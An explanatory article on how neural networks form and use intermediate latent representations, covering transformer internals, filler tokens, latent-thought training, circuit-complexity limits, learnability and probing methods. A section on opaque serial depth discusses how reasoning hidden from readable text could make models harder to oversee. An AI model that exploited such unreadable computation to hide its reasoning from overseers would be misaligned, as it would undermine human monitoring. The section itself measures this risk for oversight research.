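# How intermediate latent representations help neural networks reason, and how to test whether they are used

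## What an intermediate latent representation is

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of simple arithmetic stages. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern these stages. When the trained network runs, each stage produces numbers called activations and passes them to the next. A user sees the input and output but not the activations in between. A latent representation is a pattern in these hidden activations that carries information. It is intermediate when that information is a partial result that a step-by-step solution needs.

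Suppose a network receives three numbers and must output (a + b) × c. Given 2, 3 and 4, it should output 20. The network might first add 2 and 3 to get the intermediate value 5, represented by some pattern of activations, and then multiply by 4. It might instead add 2 × 4 to 3 × 4, without ever computing 5. Or it might have memorized the answer for these three numbers during training and do no arithmetic. All three methods give 20, so we can't tell from the output alone which one the network used.

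A question in words can have the same structure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". This is a two-hop question because one fact leads from webs to the spider and another leads from the spider to eight. The spider is the bridge entity. It plays the same role as 5 in the sum, and the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. As with the sum, a network could in principle skip this step, linking webs and legs directly to "8" without ever representing a spider.

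### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design that treats text as a row of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each token position the network keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. At the start this vector encodes little more than which token stands there. It then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer adds something to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update as a plain sum:

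new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Because layers add to the vector, later layers can still read what an early layer wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. This is why the residual stream is described as a shared communication channel, a description that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) credits to Elhage and colleagues in 2021.

A feed-forward part works on one position at a time, while attention fetches information only from the current position and earlier ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally that, as a result, components can communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. In "(2 + 3) × 4 =", each digit has its own position, so no feed-forward part can add 2 and 3 until attention has brought them to the same position.

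Experiments on real models roughly fit this picture. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, expressions with three numbers and two operators. When a partial result appeared in the residual stream, it was always just after a feed-forward block. Deleting the first layer's attention output made 95.7% of the answers wrong, although that layer's attention presumably does much besides arithmetic.

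A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next one. For every position and layer, attention produces a key, which helps determine how much later positions draw on that position, and a value, the content they receive from it ("value" here is a technical term unrelated to intermediate values). The network stores both in its key-value cache, so it does not recompute the old positions. The cache grows with every token, and Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, describe it as the state in which a standard transformer keeps its history.

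Attention in a given layer can read from the cache only what the layers below it have produced, which matters for multi-step problems. If the 5 first appears in layer 20, only layer 21 and the layers above it can read it from later positions.

### Where a partial result can sit

Intermediate latent representations are easiest to see across the layers of a single forward pass. In computing (2 + 3) * 4, early layers gather 2 and 3, middle layers form 5, and later layers multiply it by 4, all before the network produces a new token. *Verbalizable Representations* reports something close to this in Claude Opus 4.5, given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Anthropic's researchers used a tool that lists the words a layer's activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the list a little over two thirds of the way through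 the layers, 42 about 8% of the layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. When the researchers altered activations at those depths, the effects on the computation confirmed this order.

A network can also compute in extra token positions, such as the dots after the question in "(2 + 3) × 4 = . . . .". These filler tokens carry no information, but each has its own residual stream in which the layers can do work. According to a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the layers compute at the filler positions, which can attend to the question, and the pass that produces the answer retrieves the results through the stored keys and values. Filler tokens placed before the question would not help in this way, because their positions could not attend to it.

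*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler tokens can work as well as written reasoning on certain tasks, though commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. Newer models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, and adding filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Filler gives the model more token positions to compute at in every layer but adds no layers, so the restriction on the cache still applies.

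Feeding a vector back as input lifts that restriction. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, sets out the difference from ordinary text generation. Normally the network turns its final vector into one token and throws the rest of the vector's information away. Coconut, a training method that Hao and colleagues introduced, skips this conversion and uses the final vector itself as the input at the next position. The result of the top layer thus re-enters at the bottom, and a 5 that took twenty layers to form is available to layer 1. Such a vector is a latent thought. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes one step as a pair of equations:

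h = F(question, latent inputs so far)

next latent input = g(h)

Here F is the whole transformer, h is the vector it produces at the last position, and g either leaves h unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of steps, the network returns to producing text. Coconut trains a model to do this by replacing parts of its written reasoning with latent steps, in stages. A related method, CODI, trains the model to compress its written reasoning into the vectors.

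A network can feed its results back without adding a new position. A looped transformer, for example, sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times, which in effect makes the stack taller. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) therefore groups looping with computation inside the layers. It also describes another family of methods, which refines a whole block of latent vectors together. Authors group these methods differently, but the important property of a partial result is which later computation can access it.

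### The contrast with written steps

In a written chain of thought, the model produces "2 + 3 = 5" as text and then reads it like any other text. The 5 returns to the bottom of the stack here too, so writing also avoids the restriction on the cache. Unlike a latent thought, the written partial result has to be expressed in the model's vocabulary, so anyone can read it, or change it to 6 and see how the later text changes. If the activations supported both 5 and 6, the text would still have to name one of them, whereas a latent thought could in principle carry both forward.

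According to Zhu and colleagues, a token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of some 33,000, while a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many. The larger figure measures storage, and a network may not fill all of that space with useful information. In the running example, 15 bits are more than enough to represent the 5.

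Written steps do not replace hidden ones. The model produces each written token with a full forward pass, and partial results may form in that pass before they appear in any text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes between the meaning of the written text, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of extra computation from the added tokens. Asking a model to write out its steps usually changes all three at once, so a higher score with written reasoning is poor evidence about which of them caused the improvement. The same is true of a higher score with filler tokens or latent thoughts.

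### Present, used and helpful

Claims about intermediate values come in three strengths, and the weaker ones do not deliver the stronger.

An intermediate value is present, or decodable, if an observer can recover it from the activations, either directly or with a probe, a small model that learns to predict the value from them. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues looked for partial results in the 4,401 expressions that LLaMA answered correctly, and in 63.6% of them the partial result appeared as the top-ranked token at some layer. In the rest, it may have been missing or present in a form their method could not read. Decoding a value also doesn't prove that the network computed it. If the activations merely hold copies of 2 and 3, a probe can add them itself and output 5. Merin (2026) shows in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that such copies are common. Every input token that Merin varied, even an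 irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last position of the prompt.

The network uses the value if its answer depends on that representation. To test this in the running example, we would overwrite the 5 with a 7, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output changes from 20 to 28. The usual method, patching, takes the replacement activations from another run. A network that multiplies out the bracket would still answer 20, even if the 5 could be read from its activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the longer paper for general readers, compares a representation that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks the game without affecting it.

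Merin found both cases within a single prompt. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", and it never wrote the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire vector there did not change the answer at any tested layer up to 20. At the city's token, the same replacement in early layers changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. A claim that a model uses a representation therefore always has to specify the token and layer.

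A claim that a model uses a representation also needs to specify the task. In *Verbalizable Representations*, "Spanish" could be read from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations whenever it processed a Spanish passage. Replacing that representation with "French" changed the model's reply when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language in some other way for that task. In the spider example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The successful swaps are strong evidence that the model used the representation for those questions. The failures are harder to interpret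 because the edit may have missed part of the representation or the model may have reached its answer another way.

Using an intermediate value is helpful if it makes the network's answers more accurate or reliable than they would otherwise be. Suppose the network adds incorrectly, forms a 6 instead of a 5, and outputs 24. Using the 6 led to a wrong answer, whereas a network with a stored table would have output the correct answer, 20. Ouali and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a useful latent thought, which must help produce the right answer "rather than merely changing it".

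Anthropic reports that deleting the most active word-like patterns in Claude reduces its performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero. This shows that the trained model depends on these patterns, but it doesn't prove that they provide a benefit, because a model trained without them from the start might have found another way to reach the same answers. To show a benefit, researchers need a matched control, which is a comparison model or run that differs only in the feature that is supposed to help.

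A better score also does not establish that a model uses intermediate latent representations. Kshirsagar trained a chess-playing language model with latent thoughts and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. Yet performance stayed the same when Kshirsagar replaced the latent thoughts with one fixed vector or with random noise of matching size, so their content had no detectable effect on the model's play. In a milder case from Merin, the looped model Ouro-1.4B goes from 6.5% on school maths problems after one loop to 23% after four. Almost all of the gain arrives with the second loop, which also improves the model's scores on tests that involve no arithmetic. A general improvement would produce the same pattern whether or not the model computed partial sums.

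From here on, a network is reliable to the extent that it stays accurate on unseen combinations and longer chains as well as on the cases it was trained on. Accuracy on the training cases is not enough, because the network may have memorised them. With single digits from 1 to 9 there are only 729 triples (a, b, c), and a network could memorise the answer to every one, so perfect accuracy on them would not show that it can add. A harder test leaves some combinations out of training. For example, the network might be trained on (2 + 3) × 4 and (1 + 4) × 6, but never on (2 + 3) × 6. If it forms the same representation of 5 each time and can multiply any 5 by 6, it should get the new combination right, whereas a network that only memorised answers would have none stored for it. Longer chains, such as ((a + b) × c + d) × e, test whether the network can keep using one partial result to compute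 the next.

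## Why intermediate states could make reasoning possible or easier to learn

An intermediate value might matter because a problem takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass can perform, so the network has to store a partial result and continue from it. It might also make a problem easier to learn. Some problems can be solved in one pass, but training rarely finds weights that solve them unless partial results guide it. Most of the theory concerns what a network can compute, which is a poor predictor of what it will learn.

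### How many steps fit in one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a network must give their final order after n instructions, each of which permutes the cups by position. The obvious method carries out the instructions one at a time, keeping the current order as its intermediate value, and takes n sequential steps. A faster method merges instructions, because two successive rearrangements are equivalent to one. With eight instructions, the network can merge neighbouring pairs to get four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, and 1,024 instructions take only ten.

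The merges within a round can happen in parallel at different token positions, but each round depends on the previous round's results. Serial depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another. In a transformer, each layer processes all positions at once and passes its results only to later layers, so the number of layers limits the number of rounds, however long the input is.

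Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the merging method needs at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n instructions. The proof covers every task of this type, meaning any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input from left to right (a regular language). By this formula, 29 layers can handle 64 instructions and 77 layers can handle 262,144. The limit is real but not severe for a single task of this kind, because a large model has enough layers for any list of instructions it is likely to be given, provided that its weights implement the method.

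### What is proved and what is assumed

Some tasks that look serial can be done in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A network could flip a running bit at every 1, but it can also use attention to count all the 1s at once and then check whether the count is odd. Mathematicians also know fixed-depth methods for tracking up to four cups. They know none for five, and complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that one exists.

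Complexity theorists model parallel computation as a circuit of simple gates, whose depth is the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. These gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, and they can take any number of inputs. NC¹ circuits have no majority gates and each gate takes only a few inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹ (*LED*, 2026). A fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰.

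David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Almost everyone assumes they differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would need a kind of lower bound that *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls a central open problem. The paper notes that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

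AI systems have since settled several old questions in complexity theory, but not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, and none separates the two classes. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

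Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates, is strictly weaker than TC⁰. Parity, for example, is in TC⁰ but outside AC⁰, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reviews the exponential lower bounds known for AC⁰. Real networks store numbers at a fixed precision, often 16 bits, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision can't go beyond AC⁰. So the claim that such a network can't track five cups over arbitrarily long lists needs no unproved assumption, though it doesn't determine the length at which a given model will fail.

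### What written steps, repeated layers and padding add

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the analysis to filler tokens, or padding. The results below combine this paper with *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* and earlier work on chain of thought, for inputs of length n. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomially many steps, and TCᵈ is like TC⁰ except that the depth can grow as (log n)ᵈ.

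| Added to a fixed-depth transformer | What it can then compute |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n written steps | The five cups, and other problems as hard as any in NC¹ |
| Polynomially many written steps | All of P |
| Polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| A block of layers repeated about log n times | The five cups; with padding, also whether a graph links two points |
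| Padding and about (log n)ᵈ repetitions | Exactly TCᵈ |

A model can solve the cups problem by writing down the order after each instruction. Each forward pass then has to apply only one rearrangement to an order it can read in the text, but the model needs n passes, one after another.

Repeating a block log n times helps where writing log n steps does not, because each repetition updates the vectors at every position and so can halve the number of instructions left to merge. A written step adds one token from a fixed vocabulary, so a text of log n tokens has only polynomially many possible versions. A shallow circuit can replace the written steps by checking all of these versions in parallel and picking the one that the model would have written.

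For graphs, the repeated block decides whether a chain of links leads from one vertex (point) to another by doubling the path length it covers in each repetition. The network starts with a table of which pairs of vertices are directly linked. In each repetition, a padding token assigned to the vertices i, k and j checks whether the table already connects i to k and k to j. If it does for any k, the network marks i and j as connected. The table therefore covers paths of up to 1, 2, 4 and then 8 links, and ten repetitions are enough for 1,000 vertices. However, the construction is very wide, since it uses n³ padding tokens, or a billion for 1,000 vertices. Small trained transformers seem to learn something similar. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites earlier work which found that they keep a set of reachable vertices for each vertex, and that these sets grow exponentially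 with depth.

Repeated layers can also imitate written reasoning. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops in the setting they study. If the number of loops grows only as a power of log n, however, a looped transformer probably can't solve some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. This limit depends on another unproved assumption, that some problems in P can't be solved quickly in parallel.

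Padding on its own is different because it adds width. Suppose the question is whether any word occurs twice in a text of n words. With one padding token for every pair of positions, the tokens can compare all the pairs in a single layer, and attention in the next layer can check whether any pair matched. A condition on three positions needs about n³ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof generalises this by using padding tokens to hold the truth value of a logical formula for every combination of values its variables can take. The number of layers matches how deeply the formula is nested.

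Padding adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. In the cups task, it provides more places to merge instructions but no extra round of merging.

### A whole search in one vector

Latent thoughts lengthen the chain of computation by feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer. Written tokens also do this, so the more interesting question is what a vector can carry that a token can't. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a graph task in which a two-layer transformer must identify which of two candidate vertices can be reached from a root.

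Take a graph with the links R→A, R→B, A→C, B→E and X→Y. The root is R, and the candidates are E and Y. The prompt lists each link as its start vertex, its end vertex and a marker. In the first layer, attention copies the two vertices into the marker's position, so that each marker holds a complete link. The first thought, before any search, is simply the vector for R. In the second layer, this thought attends to every link that starts from a vertex it contains, and adds the end vertices to itself. A feed-forward step then clears away noise and gives all the vertices in the sum equal weight. The sequence is

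thought 0 = R

thought 1 = (R + A + B) / √3

thought 2 = (R + A + B + C + E) / √5

where each letter stands for that vertex's vector, and the division keeps the length at 1. After two steps the network compares the thought with both candidates. The vectors for different vertices are at right angles, so the overlap with E is 1/√5, about 0.45, and the overlap with Y is 0. It answers E.

A model that writes its steps has to name one vertex at a time. If it goes from R to A, it reaches C, finds a dead end and has to return to try B. The latent version follows both branches at the same time. The number of thoughts it needs is at most the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of links separating any two connected vertices. With written steps, the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer takes on the order of n² steps on a graph with n vertices. This is an upper bound, and it is unclear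 whether fewer written steps would be enough.

The construction needs wide vectors to search in parallel. Keeping all the token vectors at right angles requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but real models have many times more tokens than their vectors have dimensions. Vectors that are nearly at right angles could be used instead, with some interference. Each thought also stores only a set of vertices, not the routes to them. Thought 2 shows that E is reachable but does not record that the route went through B, so a task that asks for the path would need something extra. The method is also slow on long, thin graphs. A chain of 1,000 vertices takes up to 999 thoughts, while the doubling method needs ten repetitions.

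Neither latent nor written reasoning steps are better in general. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises a formal comparison by Xu and Sato, who find that latent steps support more efficient parallel computation when the computation is deterministic, while written steps have an advantage in approximate counting and sampling. Each token in a written chain of thought is sampled, so a model can estimate a quantity by producing many random samples. Latent steps lack this randomness unless someone adds it. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought* itself proves the narrower result that one can replace more or fewer of the written steps with latent ones when simulating a given machine. Its construction doesn't show that an arbitrary model could do the same.

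### Depth that nobody can read

Text also gives an outside reader something to read partway through the computation. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation between one human-readable point and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026) calculates it by treating the network as a circuit. A multiplication or an activation function counts as 1, and a sum of k numbers counts as log₂ k, rounded up, because pairs can be added in parallel. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3, for a total of 9.

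In an ordinary language model, this count restarts with each written token. With latent thoughts, it keeps rising until the model writes something. The result can depend heavily on which intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising a draft in several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque serial depth at no more than 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If people can interpret the intermediate drafts, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure.

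*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (November 2026) proposes a related measure, NLS depth, and argues that switching to architectures with much more of it would make models harder to oversee. It finds that NLS depth has increased little among open models since GPT-4, with the recent exception of Kimi K3, and raises the possibility that OpenAI's Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors. These figures are upper limits on the length of a hidden chain of reasoning, and a model may use only a small part of what its architecture permits.

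### Why partial results make a task easier to learn

Parity is an easy function to represent, as the counting method shows. It can nevertheless be extremely hard to learn. Give a network strings of 100 random bits, and let the right answer be the parity of 20 of them, without revealing which 20. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible choices. Worse, the training signal gives almost no hint of progress. If the network has identified 19 of the 20 bits, its guesses are still no better than a coin toss, because the last bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes that make it slightly less wrong, and here hardly any small change does. (The problem isn't hard for every method. With clean data, a computer can find the 20 bits by solving a set of linear equations.)

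Now suppose the training data also includes the running parity after each relevant bit. The function from input to answer is the same, but the relevant bits can be found one at a time. Each new value depends only on the previous value and one more bit, so each of the 20 stages has at most 100 candidates, and choosing the right one reduces the error immediately. This replaces one search through 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities with 20 easy searches.

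In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove that a simple recurrent network can learn a task by gradient descent if the task splits into polynomially many simple parts, each depending on only a few earlier results, and the training data includes the result of each part. Without these intermediate results, some of the same tasks, including parity, are unlearnable in practice. The theorem covers intermediate results that appear in the sequence as inputs and targets. It doesn't show that a network will form them in its hidden activations when trained only on questions and answers.

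Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, try to identify which tasks have this problem. Their "globality degree" is roughly the smallest number of input tokens you must look at together to learn anything about the answer beyond what you could learn from how often each token appears. It is high for the parity task above and for long chains of syllogisms, where a few premises alone give no information about whether the conclusion follows. Their experiments, and proofs that rest on additional assumptions, indicate that ordinary transformers can't efficiently learn tasks of high globality from scratch.

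They found that extra room for intermediate work does not remove the barrier if training does not supervise that work. Supervised steps that break the task into local parts do remove it. Giving a network filler tokens or latent steps may therefore not be enough for hidden reasoning, even where the expressivity theorems guarantee that a solution exists. Some supervised steps, however, teach the training cases but do not carry over to longer problems.

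Partial results can also help when the training data rarely mentions two related things together. For example, some texts about spiders mention webs and others mention eight legs, but few mention both. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) study an artificial version of this situation in *Why think step by step?*. They trained language models on samples from networks of random variables, showing them only small groups of neighbouring variables at a time. When two variables had never appeared together, a model estimated one from the other more accurately if it first generated the variables in between. The advantage depended on the groups following the real dependencies between variables, and it disappeared when the training data showed the two variables together.

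These arguments are about steps that a model writes or receives as text, so applying them to hidden steps takes more work. One approach is to train a model with written steps and then remove them. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the small model GPT-2 to multiply with its working written out, then removed the working a few tokens at a time during training. The model ended up multiplying two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Standard training on answers failed beyond four digits. GPT-2 evidently had enough layers to produce these answers, but standard training had failed to find the right weights.

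### From what a network can represent to what it learns

An expressivity theorem shows that suitable weights exist. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature has concentrated on this question and neglected learnability. Merrill and Sabharwal are an exception. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, they also train networks on the cups problem, restricted to the 60 even permutations of five items. They trained each network on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence it could track with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several runs. Doubling that length took about 4.8 additional layers, close to the 4 in their theorem. Their fitted curve gives a length of about 300 permutations for a 24-layer network. Adding width helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network extended the length by only about seven permutations.

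The training results closely match the theory here, but the networks received supervision on every intermediate result. The correct label at each position was the product of all the permutations so far. The experiment doesn't show that the networks would have learned as much from final answers alone, and the work on parity gives reason to doubt it.

Training results also give some support to the idea of search in superposition. Zhu, Hao and colleagues report that a two-layer model with latent thoughts beat a 12-layer model with written ones on their graph task. They also report that the vectors came to represent several branches, although the training showed only the best path. Whether trained models search this way is a question for later tests. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. The quantity that controls how strongly a thought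 favours particular links stays bounded during training, so the model never rules out all branches but one. The analysis depends on mild assumptions and covers one type of problem.

Even when a network learns a task, the theorems don't determine which intermediate values it will form. A network that follows the cups one instruction at a time represents their order after the third instruction, then after the fourth. A network that combines neighbouring instructions may represent the joint effect of instructions 5 to 8, which isn't the order of the cups at any moment. A researcher who looked only for the running order could fail to find it in the middle layers, even if the network solved the task perfectly.

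## Reading hidden states: what probes and lenses show

Suppose a network computing (2 + 3) × 4 has just added 2 and 3. Its thousands of activations are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to find the 5. They can train a probe to predict it from the activations, or they can use a lens, which passes the activations through the network's own output stage to show which words score highest. Neither method changes the computation, so a readout alone can't show whether the network's answer depends on the 5.

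### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether the sum a + b is present at the "=" token in layer 12. We run the network on many problems and save the vector h at that token and layer. We label each vector with the correct sum, which we know because we wrote the problems. With digits from 1 to 9 there are 17 possible sums, from 2 to 18. We then fit a linear probe to part of the data:

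probabilities of the 17 sums = softmax(Wh + k)

W has one row of weights for each sum. Multiplying a row by h gives that sum a score, k adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and k while the network's own weights stay frozen. We then test the probe on vectors left out of its training.

With only 729 different problems and vectors of 3,000 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the vectors encode the intermediate result. Testing on a random subset of the problems is also too lenient. If (2 + 3) × 4 is in the training data and (2 + 3) × 7 is in the test data, the probe may have memorised that "2 + 3" goes with 5. A stricter test trains the probe without any problem that begins with 2 + 3, then tests it on those problems.

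If the probe passes this test, the vector contains enough information to determine the sum, in a form that weighted sums can extract. Attention and feed-forward blocks also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers could easily extract the information too. Success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence that the information is easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input.

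Even a linear probe, however, can do the adding itself when the vector holds only copies of a and b. If a weighted sum can recover each copy as a number, the probe can give each candidate sum s the score

s × (a + b) − s²/2

which is a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. For 2 and 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe answers 5. It will be right on every pair, including those it never saw, although the network has added nothing. Parity would be a safer target, because no linear probe can work out from separate copies of two bits whether exactly one of them is 1.

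A probe can also decode information that the network does not use, because the probe is trained only to predict labels, regardless of the network's answer. The usual reference for this problem is Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing classifiers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* cites this review when it warns that probes can reveal correlated structure without establishing a mechanism.

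### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's remedy for memorisation is to give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might get label 17 wherever it appeared. They then defined

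selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

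*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Each random label is a fixed function of the word, and the representation identifies the word, so part of the control score comes from the representation. The paper's own probe reached 74.48% on such a task and would have ranked as the least selective, which contradicts the paper's other comparisons.

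A control also has to account for any shortcut the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a given hidden state into another run would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain of thought, so a probe could score well from position alone. For its controls, the paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis still beat their controls.

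High selectivity does not show that a network has computed a partial result, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. In the running example, the control would give each pair (a, b) a random number. A linear probe reading copies of a and b would get every real sum right but fail on most of the random numbers, so its selectivity would be high even though the network had not added a and b.

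### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem and needs a comparison with networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. Their basic test keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and repeats the whole analysis B times. The p-value is

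p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

They applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using linear probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. The probes easily beat guessing at every layer, but they never did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. Limiting the probes' capacity, a remedy they cite from Belinkov's review, would not have exposed this because the probes were already linear. With probes for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test.

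The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. When Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places, the word vectors alone let the probe explain about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Only the difference between trained and random layers is evidence that the trained layers contribute something.

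Beating random networks is a low bar, as the paper itself says, and the right control depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular training method produces a pattern, the control should be a network trained without that method. Some patterns in latent thoughts also appear in such controls.

### From activations to words

A lens needs no labels. The logit lens takes the vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

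logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the network's usual rescaling, and W_U, the unembedding, is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token. The result is what the model would output if all the remaining layers added nothing. The method works fairly well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the same concept may lie along a different direction, so the output can be gibberish.

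The Jacobian lens, the tool behind Anthropic's arithmetic readout of 21, 42 and 49, corrects for this difference. Take the vector at layer ℓ and position t, change one of its numbers very slightly, and record how each number in the final layer changes, both at position t and at every later position t′. Repeating this for each number in the vector gives a table of rates of change, the Jacobian matrix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts of ordinary text, then applies the unembedding:

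J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

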